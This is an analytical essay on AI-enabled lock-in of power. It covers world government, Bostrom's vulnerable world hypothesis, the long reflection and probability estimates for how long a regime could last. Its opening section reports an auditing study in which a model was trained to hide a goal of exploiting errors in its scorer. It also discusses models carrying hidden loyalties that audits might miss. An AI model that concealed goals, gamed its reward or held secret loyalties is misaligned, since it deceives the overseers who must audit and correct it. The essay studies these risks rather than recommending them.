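Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to spread control over AI before anyone can abuse it. They recommend that companies share their most capable systems with several outside groups, so that nobody has exclusive access, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. But a model that could help a legislature detect a plot might also help a criminal break into a bank, and spies could steal the model from any group that has access. Sharing it only with trusted auditors and public bodies reduces these risks, though somebody has to decide which of them to trust.

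Audits might also find a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. Nobody was trying to cover up the goal's origins, so a hostile company could probably make an auditor's job harder. The experiment is still fairly encouraging, as long as the company lets auditors do much more than chat with the model.

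The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, does include outside audits. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four measures:

- Controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking.
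- An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor. A company that broke its promise would risk little more than embarrassment, although the signatories acknowledge that turning these measures into law later might make sense.

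The accord is also aimed mainly at AI that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Its stated purpose is that each company's technology "behaves as intended", but a model with a hidden loyalty to the chief executive would behave as he intended. An auditor who examined the model's alignment closely might still discover the loyalty, and an independent board committee would be a useful place to report it. None of the four measures limits who may command the most capable systems or what a government may ask those systems to do.

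A government body may address that gap. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Its members are senior executive branch officials, so any limits they recommend on a president's use of AI would apply to the person who appointed them.

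## What changes when no rival state is left

A ruler who had replaced his soldiers and clerks with loyal AI would have little to fear from his own people. But he would not control other countries' armies, so other states could still overthrow him and end his doctrine.

### What rivals do to a regime

Rival states can conquer a regime, as the Allies conquered Nazi Germany, or outgrow it until its leaders have to choose between reform and weakness. They can also shelter its exiles. Lenin wrote in Switzerland, and Khomeini sent recorded sermons home from Iraq and France, before each returned to lead a revolution. Emigrants with no political plans can do a regime as much damage. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it within weeks. *Singleton*, a LessWrong forum post on the risks of world government, questions whether the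 Eastern bloc would have collapsed if its people had had nowhere to go.

Rivals also show people another way to live. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin credits the West's example with an important part in the fall of communism. But exposure to a rival can also help a regime. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those who could not, most of whom lived around Dresden, and found that the viewers were more content with the communist regime. They seem to have watched mainly to escape daily life.

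A foreign enemy can help a tyrant by providing the usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers. One reader on Econlib argued that a would-be world despot would lack this excuse. That is a fair point, but Stalin found most of his victims at home and accused many of them of working for foreigners. A world ruler could accuse people of working for a secret conspiracy instead.

Foreign intervention removed only 5% of the dictators who fell in Svolik's data, so a regime might gain little from having no rival states if insiders could still overthrow its leader. It would gain much more if AI had already made those insiders unnecessary.

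No historical society has completely lacked an outside world. *Singleton* suggests Tokugawa Japan, the secure centre of the Roman Empire and isolated villages as the nearest cases, but says that none fits well. Another Econlib reader mentions ancient Egypt, whose state broke up around 2200 BC without a foreign conquest. The kings who later reunited it revived much the same idea of divine kingship. This is slight evidence that isolation protects a doctrine better than a government.

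### How the last rival could disappear

A dominant power is a state, alliance, company or institution that no other actor could defeat or outgrow. Conquest is the oldest way to become one. MacAskill, in a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thinks conquest may well be the most likely way for one set of values to take over the world. Attempting it is currently close to suicidal because the victims could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

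New technology might remove that protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a missile defence so good that its owner could strike first without fearing retaliation. Other states that learned of it in advance might attack before it was ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, so a state might build such an arsenal quickly and in secret.

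A country could also become dominant by growing, without fighting anyone. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, whereas the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI does as much research as humans, total research effort will grow far faster, probably fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, which would speed up economic growth too.

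They use a toy model to show what this could do to a small lead. Suppose that the size of each economy at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *tⁿ*, and that the leader is further along the same curve by a fixed time *c*. The leader's economy is then larger than the follower's by a factor of

*R = e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ)*

If *n* is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating and *R* rises. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. The table adds three cases in which the lead does not run away like this:

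| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating growth (*n* = 2) | 2.7 | 20 | 148 | 1,097 |
| Steady exponential growth (*n* = 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Slowing growth (*n* = 0.5) | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Accelerating growth, but the follower halves its delay each period | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

In the top row, the follower stays exactly one period behind the leader, however large the ratio between their sizes becomes. So the leader has to turn its size into control within that period. If growth hits a ceiling because useful inventions or materials run out, the follower catches up one period after the leader stops growing.

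Growth may not accelerate for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress wherever research needs lengthy or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Followers can also copy, buy or steal the leader's inventions. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States did, with help from spies. A country also can't safely conquer another that can destroy its cities, however much larger its economy is. After 1945, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and about half of the world's manufacturing, but it did not take over the world. Perhaps its voters would not have accepted the losses, though that would not deter a ruler with an AI army.

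But the model also leaves out ways to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. It gives both countries the same growth curve, but a country that grows faster will pull away even without acceleration. If the American economy had grown at 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states might grow faster than democracies in an industrial explosion, by saving more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. A leader could also claim scarce minerals, the high seas or resources in space before anyone else could reach them. Russia expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and much of that land is still Russian. In space, a country might dominate all others without taking anything they already had.

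Finally, states might create a world government by agreement, perhaps to stop a dangerous arms race, and someone might capture it later. Somin asks readers to imagine a democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. He puts the risk over a century at 37%, but that is the chance that the democracy survives. The risk is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

The correction strengthens his argument, but the result assumes a constant yearly risk. *Singleton* tentatively concludes from history that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after a regime's first few generations. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every 20 years, the chance of capture would be about 32% over the first century and about 33% over all time. Capture of a national government often doesn't last, because its citizens can find help abroad. Citizens of a world government would have no foreign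 state to turn to, so a single capture might be permanent.

### Several permanent regimes

A world with many states could also stop changing. Defence-dominance means that holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it once people had invented nearly everything they ever would. Conquest would then stop, and each regime with a stable doctrine at home could keep that doctrine indefinitely.

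Defence-dominance would also ease Caplan's dilemma, since falling behind is dangerous only if stronger neighbours can exploit it. If every state could deter invasion as North Korea does, rivals could no longer conquer a regime or punish it for being poor. They could still take in its exiles and show its people another way to live, as long as those people could leave or get news from abroad.

Nobody knows whether attack or defence will have the advantage. Drone swarms now cost much less to build than to stop, which favours attackers. Defenders might have the advantage around distant stars, because anyone attacking at close to the speed of light would have to fly through dust the defenders had scattered. If so, whoever settled a star first might keep it for good, and a single race or auction could fix the distribution of power for a very long time.

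States might also make their rivalry permanent by treaty. MacAskill imagines two countries that build all their military and police AI to obey an agreement and let each other inspect the systems. Such a treaty could prevent a terrible war, but it could also bind both countries long after they came to regret it. Two dictators could also use one to promise never to shelter each other's exiles.

Life under the worst of ten permanent regimes might be no better than life under a world dictator, since the border would be closed and nobody would come to help. For humanity as a whole, though, the difference is large. Suppose, for illustration, that each regime has an even chance of enforcing a terrible doctrine. With a single world regime, there would be a 50% chance that everyone lived under one. With ten independent regimes, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. Dividing the world would therefore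 make the worst outcome much less likely, but on average half of humanity would live under a terrible doctrine in either case.

The average could improve if the better societies took people in or persuaded others to copy them, and it could get worse if the regimes fought. The regimes might not be independent either. Orwell's three superpowers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* have different official philosophies but almost identical societies. If every government could buy the same surveillance systems and loyal AI, ten regimes might all go wrong together.

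### Catastrophes that only a central power could prevent

Rival states protect people from a permanent world tyranny, but they also build nuclear weapons and race to deploy dangerous technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* lists war, new weapons, pandemics and climate change among the problems that supporters want a world state to solve. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) explains that states might not solve them voluntarily because powerful states would rather leave the burden to others. A world government could make every state contribute its share.

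*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents the most demanding version of this case. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs happen to be much harder to build. If they were this easy, deterrence would fail, because a few people want mass destruction even if they would die too. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them today, and each could destroy a city.

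His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
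- People and states have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation whatever it cost them.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough, so the remedies are preventive policing and global governance. To show what the policing might require, he describes a tag worn around everyone's neck, with cameras and microphones that an AI monitors for signs of a planned attack. If the tag cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Every country would have to take part, since one that refused could become a base for an attack that killed billions. The system would also need to exist beforehand, because a government could not build it in the few days between a discovery and its misuse.

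Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", and that if a bad enough ideology captured it, people might never again be able to try an alternative. A surveillance system held in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for use by whoever gained control of it. But he suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might be safer than one built in fear after the loss of a city. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether its dangers justify the remedy.

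Hanson's reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had seen no data showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to. He quotes Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar, found the AK-47 and nuclear bombs about equal, and saw no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This counts against the claim that a steady trend is already under way. It bears less on Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single black ball would be enough and might come without any trend.

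### The case against a world government

Caplan and Somin think a world government would be more dangerous than the problems it is meant to solve. They can accept that it would probably begin as a decent democracy, but they argue that nobody could repair it if it failed. People who leave a badly run country improve their own lives at once and put pressure on its government. Somin thinks this works better than voting, because one vote almost never changes a result and voters have little reason to inform themselves. A world state would remove that option, along with the competition that shows which policies work and the foreign armies that now make some dictators hesitate before using the worst weapons on their own people. Somin imagines a world ruler using nuclear weapons on a rebellious city as a warning.

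He guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%. But supporters of world government ask people to take unlikely catastrophes seriously, and he replies that they should treat the risk of tyranny the same way.

Somin also denies that the world needs such a government. A handful of large powers emit most greenhouse gases and own most banks, and each knows that an agreement would fail without it, so they have good reason to keep their promises. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut ozone-destroying pollution without a world state. This argument is convincing for harms that the large powers cause themselves, but weaker for Bostrom's engineered pandemic, where one small country or laboratory could ruin everybody's efforts. Even two superpowers achieved only limited disarmament in decades of talks about nuclear weapons.

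A world government might not bring peace. One reader of *Singleton* pointed out that wars between states would become civil wars unless people accepted the world government's authority, and people often reject the governments they have now. Koenig-Archibugi, however, argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a global state need not be a tyranny. Existing federations are some evidence for this, though each has had foreign neighbours.

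The dispute depends partly on how bad the prevented catastrophe would be. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. That would be horrifying, but the survivors could probably recover, whereas people under a permanent world tyranny could not. Anyone who cares mainly about the very long run should therefore accept a serious risk of such a tyranny only to prevent extinction or something equally final. People who give more weight to those alive today could reasonably accept more central power.

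Bostrom's argument also supports less power than a full world government would have. It requires the ability to stop acts that over 99% of people strongly oppose, such as releasing a plague, and to prevent wars that could end civilisation. It doesn't require a world authority over schools, taxes or religion. But cameras able to find secret laboratories could also be used to find people printing banned texts.

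### The lock-in paradox and the long reflection

MacAskill wants to keep the future open, but thinks society may need to make certain institutions and ideas permanent to prevent a far more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". He fears that if nothing were made permanent, the ideologies best at building military power would eliminate the rest. His proposals include protecting some forms of free speech, encouraging political experiments, and setting international rules that stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from taking over a market.

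A constitution that forbids a president to cancel elections limits what voters can choose today so that they can still choose later. A similar rule limiting the most powerful country would be hard to enforce, because that would take something even more powerful.

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a period in which the world is safe from catastrophe and people work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, collects proposals for its length that range from centuries to a million years. The argument for waiting is that if civilisation could last a million years, a thousand years of thought would use a thousandth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the remaining years even slightly better, and an early mistake might be impossible to undo.

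The forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's objection to the idea. He argues that millions of small choices about work, families and technology ordinarily add up, within a few decades, to social changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a true world government, with much stronger control than preventing nuclear war would take. People who grew up under it would come to see a static world as normal, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end and the reflection could last forever.

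In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson raises the same objection to the lock-in paradox and points out that MacAskill doesn't consider it. People with enough power to limit competition between countries could freeze values without being wicked, if they felt sure that they already knew the right ones.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and improve their morals. Moral ideas have often changed when people's lives changed, and philosophers in a static world might mostly refine the opinions they started with.

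One participant in the forum thread thinks that even a permanent reflection would be better than an AI that destroyed humanity. Hanson ranks a permanent reflection below a world of freely competing brain emulations. Many of his critics would hate that world, so part of the disagreement is about values. Another participant argues that AGI will probably arrive long before a reflection lasting centuries could finish, and that the reflection's conclusions might come too late to matter.

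Hanson's objection is strongest against a period of reflection that stops all irreversible change. MacAskill wants political experiments as well as debate, and those would be hard to run in a society that allowed no such change. A narrower version would delay only a few acts, such as sending self-copying probes to other stars or giving AI systems commitments that nobody can revoke. Hanson accepts that societies might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But even a narrow ban could need thorough enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. Once industry had spread into space, the enforcers might have to watch everyone with a large power supply, and a probe that got away would be almost impossible to catch.

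### Could divided power, expiry dates or exit help?

Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system so that it works only when several independent parties consent. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of failing to cooperate in a real emergency. If all five must agree, the chance that every one is corrupt is 0.001%, but at least one will fail to cooperate in about 41% of emergencies. If any three are enough, the chances of abuse and paralysis are each about 0.9%.

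This answers part of Hanson's objection, because no single body could freeze values. But the parties would have to be independent, with their own staff and sources of information, and AI from different developers. If one government appointed all five, or one model advised them all, there would again be a single point of failure.

Hanson worries that if a long reflection continues until a large majority votes to end it, a minority can veto ending it and make it permanent. An expiry date addresses this by letting a minority end the reflection, for instance after 30 years, unless a large majority votes to renew it. This guards against permanence but makes protection from catastrophe less reliable, since the danger might outlast the reflection.

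Rulers can also ignore the date when their powers are due to expire. Roman dictators were emergency officials who normally served for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they gave up power on time. Then Sulla took the office without a fixed limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it gave several surveillance powers an expiry date, but it renewed them repeatedly until some lapsed in 2020.

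AI might make expiry dates more reliable. If an AI system can uphold a treaty forever, it should also be able to uphold one for 30 years and then shut itself down. The treaty's drafters would have to make the date impossible to change, which is a small case of MacAskill's paradox. They would also have to prevent whoever held power in year 29 from building a second system with no expiry date.

A right of exit would let people escape a mistake without first convincing others that it was one. Somin accepts that a world government might increase this freedom by letting people move between regions with different laws, but he points out that many governments restrict movement inside their own borders. The Soviet Union did so with internal passports. Moving between regions would also do little to free people from the world authority itself, which would govern every region. Complete exit would require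 a place beyond the authority's reach, where people might also build the weapons it existed to prevent. A right to leave would also be useless to minds that a regime had designed never to want to leave.

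## How long such a regime could last, and how likely it is

A regime with loyal AI and no foreign rivals might face only a small risk of losing power in any given year. It could still be unlikely to last, because even a small yearly risk adds up over time. How long it is likely to last depends on how small the risk is and whether it keeps shrinking.

### A constant yearly risk

The yearly risk of collapse, *h*, is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year falls during it. If *h* is small and never changes, the chance of lasting *T* years is very close to

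*e^(−hT)*

A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would last 50 years on average, roughly as long as the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.00007%, which is about 29,000 times lower.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years | Chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
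| 2% | 14% | about two in a billion | practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically none |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | practically none |
| 0.00007% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

Risks from different causes add up. Suppose that half of the 2% annual risk of collapse comes from the deaths of leaders and the power struggles that follow. A party that abolished ageing would remove that half, but this would only double its average life to 100 years. To last a million years, it would have to deal with nearly every other cause of collapse, including some that no regime has yet lasted long enough to face.

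Nobody knows *h* for a regime that doesn't exist yet, and this uncertainty greatly affects estimates of how long one could last. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a new regime has the usual 2% risk of losing power each year, but gives a 1% chance that it has cut the annual risk to 0.00007%. The chance that it lasts a millennium is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is the lower one. If the regime is still in power after 300 years, the observer should be about 80% sure that it is the durable kind. The short lives of past regimes are therefore weak evidence about how long the most durable future regime could last.

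### Lock-in escape velocity

The risk of a regime losing power might also fall as it ages, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", where each stage of secure rule lasts twice as long as the one before (10 years, then 20, then 40). If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting ten stages (about 10,000 years) and still has a 17% chance of lasting seventeen (about 1.3 million years).

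These chances are much better than those in the table above because each stage is twice as long as the one before but carries the same 10% risk. The yearly risk therefore falls from about 1% in the first stage to 0.002% in the tenth and 0.00002% in the seventeenth. If it stayed at 1%, the regime would have practically no chance of reaching 10,000 years.

There is an exact condition for how fast the risk per stage must shrink if the regime is to have any chance of lasting forever. If *f₁*, *f₂*, *f₃* and so on are the chances of failing at each stage, the chance of surviving them all is

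*(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃) × …*

As long as no single stage is certain to fail, this product stays above zero only if the sum *f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …* is finite. Failure chances of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%, so the regime might last forever. Failure chances of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the stage) also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the regime is certain to fall eventually.

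| Chance of failure | After 10 stages (10,000 years) | After 17 stages (1.3 million years) | After 37 stages (1.4 trillion years) | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the stage number | 74% | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Halves at every stage | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Because the sum is infinite, the regime in the middle row must in theory eventually end, but it has a 65% chance of lasting a hundred times the current age of the universe. People living under it would gain nothing from knowing that it would end someday. A regime could therefore do permanent harm while falling far short of strict permanence.

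The arithmetic doesn't show that any regime could keep its failure rate at 10% as the stages grew longer. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, so it survived the stages of 10, 20 and 40 years and fell early in the fourth. Its leaders wanted to keep power as much as any future ruler would, so if later regimes last longer, it will be because they have better means of keeping power.

MacAskill thinks that AI would supply those means and make rulers more eager to use them. In his Forethought essay, he expects an explosion of new technology to bring dangers such as cheap bioweapons and highly persuasive new ideologies. Rulers would want surveillance, at least for a while, to protect themselves from these dangers, and it would also protect their hold on power. They would not need to be unusually selfish. A liberal government might fear that leaving the future open would let fascists take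 over later, and a fascist government might have the same fear about liberals.

Rulers could also lock in their values gradually. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that they would not need to commit all the resources for stability at the start, have all the technology, or even know what they wanted to make permanent. A group unsure of its values could first make society stable in other ways and then grow more certain over hundreds of years, in which case nobody could name the date when the values became locked in.

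The point of no return could come well before anyone is able to make a regime permanent. MacAskill suggests that some of the American founders' liberal values, which have survived for 250 years, may already have passed it. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the very long-term future without planning to. This is speculative, and people in 1900 could have told a similar story about the British Empire.

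The same process could serve good ends. *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "viatopia" for a society on track to reach a nearly ideal future. It describes a scenario in which the country leading in AI pauses development for a month. Its leaders might then decide they need another month, and then several more. They could make each later decision with better information, and a month is much easier to agree on than a decade. A reader warned that people who want faster progress would see a short pause as the first step towards an endless one. They would have some reason for suspicion, because a pause that people keep extending for good reasons looks much like one that its supporters never intend to end.

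### Would an open society end up locked in anyway?

Mathematicians call a state "absorbing" if a process that enters it can never leave. *AGI and Lock-in* uses this idea to argue that some kind of lock-in is likely eventually. A society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one if the society lasts long enough. At 0.1% a year, the probability is about 10% after a century, 63% after a millennium and more than 99.99% after 10,000 years.

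Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes much the same argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He writes that societies opposed to lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, while a few years under a society that favours it could settle the matter indefinitely. He adds that a great deal could happen by 2100 if most people were digital by then and lived much faster than we do.

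The argument assumes that the yearly chance doesn't keep falling. An open society might learn to protect itself, just as a dictator might. Its total risk over all time could then stay well below 100%, as with a world government whose yearly risk of capture keeps halving. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a society in which such states have become permanently very unlikely must already have stabilised something. That seems right, but the society may have stabilised a constitution that keeps tyrants out.

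The argument also assumes that a regime could become extremely durable, so it can't establish that lock-in is possible. If free societies turn into tyrannies at a rate of 0.1% a year and tyrannies fall at 2% a year, the world will spend about 5% of its time under tyranny. If tyrannies fall at only 0.01% a year, it will spend about 91%.

Even if society ends up in an absorbing state, that state need not be a tyranny. Human extinction is also absorbing, and a free order might be. Suppose that in any year the world is three times as likely to settle into a stable free order as into a stable tyranny, and that no other absorbing states exist. The chance that it ends in tyranny is then one in four, however long it takes to settle. Anyone who accepts the argument should care mainly about which stable state is likely to come first.

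Some people doubt that values could be locked in, because history has been so changeable. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly but always ends up in a single slot. But the ball settles because friction slows it down, so the comparison is only as strong as the case that something will slow history down. MacAskill's candidates include rulers who don't die and technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered essentially everything they could. Both would remove important causes of change, but nobody knows how far away technological maturity is.

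### What the published estimates measure

Caplan gave his own estimate in *The totalitarian threat* and repeated it on Econlib (2008). He put the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. If the risk were the same in every century, that would be about 0.5% per century. 80,000 Hours also quotes the probabilities he would give under certain conditions:

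- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease
- 25% if it falls to one
- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and people keep their reproductive freedom
- 10% if the same screening becomes available under extensive government regulation

The number of countries changes his answer 250-fold, while the policy on genetic screening changes it about threefold. His figures also imply a chance of no more than 20% for a single world state, because anything higher, multiplied by 25%, would exceed his total. His estimate therefore depends largely on his judgment about world government. None of his conditions mentions AI. He wrote on Econlib that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and he told readers that if his chapter made them fear for their own future, they were taking him too seriously.

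80,000 Hours roughly estimated the chance that such a regime will become entrenched in about the next century. It assigned a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. The table shows how the result changes when one of the three estimates is different.

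| Factor changed | Risk over the century |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Chance that entrenchment is possible: 75% instead of 25% | 0.9% |
| Chance that somebody tries: 75% instead of 25% | 0.9% |
| Chance of success: 25% instead of 5% | 1.6% |
| Chance of success: 1% instead of 5% | 0.06% |
| All three raised as above | 14% |

Changing any one factor leaves the risk below 2%, but someone more pessimistic about all three would estimate a much higher risk. The 25% chance of an attempt looks low, since many leaders would have the opportunity and MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that somebody would try. The 5% chance of success may not be too low, because success requires both gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals and making the regime last.

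Because the calculation requires a decisive advantage, it also doesn't seem to include a regime that entrenches itself in one powerful country without conquering the rest. 80,000 Hours suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. It also says its figure is low partly because it expects people to resist, so the low figure is not a reason to stop resisting.

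Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate whether extreme stability would be possible once AGI exists, not how likely it is to happen. Leaving aside interference by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they are more confident that the probability of this being possible is at least 20%. They are much more confident that a society could be stable for millions of years on Earth.

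MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. His figure is not the probability of an event. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The expected variance would fall by a third if this century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two in three chance of changing nothing. It would also fall by a third if this century were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other. MacAskill's figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it covers a permanent democracy as well as a permanent tyranny.

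| Source | What the figure describes | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econlib | A totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years or more | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | A regime that gains a decisive advantage and entrenches itself | About a century | 0.3% |
| *AGI and Lock-in* | Whether trillion-year stability is feasible, given AGI | No date | At least 20% |
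| Forethought | The expected fall in the variance of the future's value | This century | About a third |

The average of these four figures, about 15%, isn't the probability of any one event, because only the first two are estimates that a tyranny will arise, and those two are for different periods and different minimum durations. The feasibility figure is better used as one input to a calculation like that of 80,000 Hours, where it would help estimate whether technology makes entrenchment possible. Even there, the standard is too high, since a regime could do terrible harm without being able to last a trillion years.

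### Doubts about permanence

Karnofsky treats lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident. He thinks most of his argument would hold even if lock-in were impossible, because this century could still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

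His main doubt is about competition, since he thinks technology could remove most other causes of change. In an extreme case, digital people could live in a virtual world programmed to reset itself whenever anything important changed. But governments made up of digital people could still attack each other. Competition would stop causing change only if one power took over, the powers divided up space and kept to the agreement, or defence became much easier than attack.

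Karnofsky distinguishes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose, competition might fill the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, or people might keep the future open, perhaps by taking deliberate steps to prevent the other two outcomes. He argues that if events this century determine which of these happens, the century is exceptionally important whatever the outcome. This position is reasonable, but it does not support the claim that a permanent tyranny is likely.

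An evolutionary psychologist raised a biological objection in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* As long as people reproduce with some genetic variation, traits that help them resist or exploit the regime will spread. The ruling family will change too, because children inherit a random half of each parent's genes, and an exceptional parent's children tend to be less exceptional. The psychologist therefore doubted that any oppressive system could last more than a hundred generations.

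A hundred generations is around 2,500 to 3,000 years, so even if this objection is right, a regime could last longer than Caplan's estimate requires. The objection is more serious over a million years. Other participants replied that a regime might take control of reproduction, breed or engineer people to be docile, or abolish ageing so that generations stopped replacing each other. One pointed out that multicellular animals have controlled their own cells for hundreds of millions of years, though cancer shows that this control sometimes fails.

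The psychologist then argued that a regime run by AI would face a dilemma. If the AI's values never change, it will be brittle, and its victims will eventually find a weakness, as prey do with a predator that has stopped evolving. If the AI adapts, its goals will change and the regime won't be permanent. This argument assumes that a system can't change its methods without changing its goals. That is not generally true, since people's immune systems keep learning to fight new infections while still serving the same end, but nobody has shown that an AGI could keep adapting for long without its goals changing. The victims might also adapt far too slowly to threaten the regime. One participant observed that humans face no serious evolutionary competition from other mammals, and another that we could probably keep farm animals under our control permanently.

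The psychologist answered that we will stop raising animals once we can make meat more cheaply without them. An AI that could do without human labour would likewise have little reason to keep an oppressed population, so the danger would be extinction rather than oppression. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would oppress people for their work, but it applies less well to a ruler, human or artificial, who wants believers. A doctrine may require people to worship or obey even when they produce nothing.

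The psychologist in the thread also objected on historical grounds, arguing that fears of permanent tyranny often come from imagining today's China with better AI, even though the Chinese Communist Party has changed its policies more over the past century than most democracies have. Another participant replied that the party had changed everything except its claim to unlimited power, and that its changes had caused a great many deaths. Both can be right, since the party gave up central planning after Mao but kept its monopoly on power.

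In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson accepts for the sake of argument that one power might dominate Earth for a very long time, but he replies that it would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and his co-authors also think that aliens are what would be most likely to disrupt an otherwise stable society. But their definition of lock-in requires only millions of years, and a billion years is about five thousand times as long as our species has existed. Hanson's argument therefore refutes the claim that a regime could last literally forever, but it doesn't address the practical worry that one could last for millions of years.

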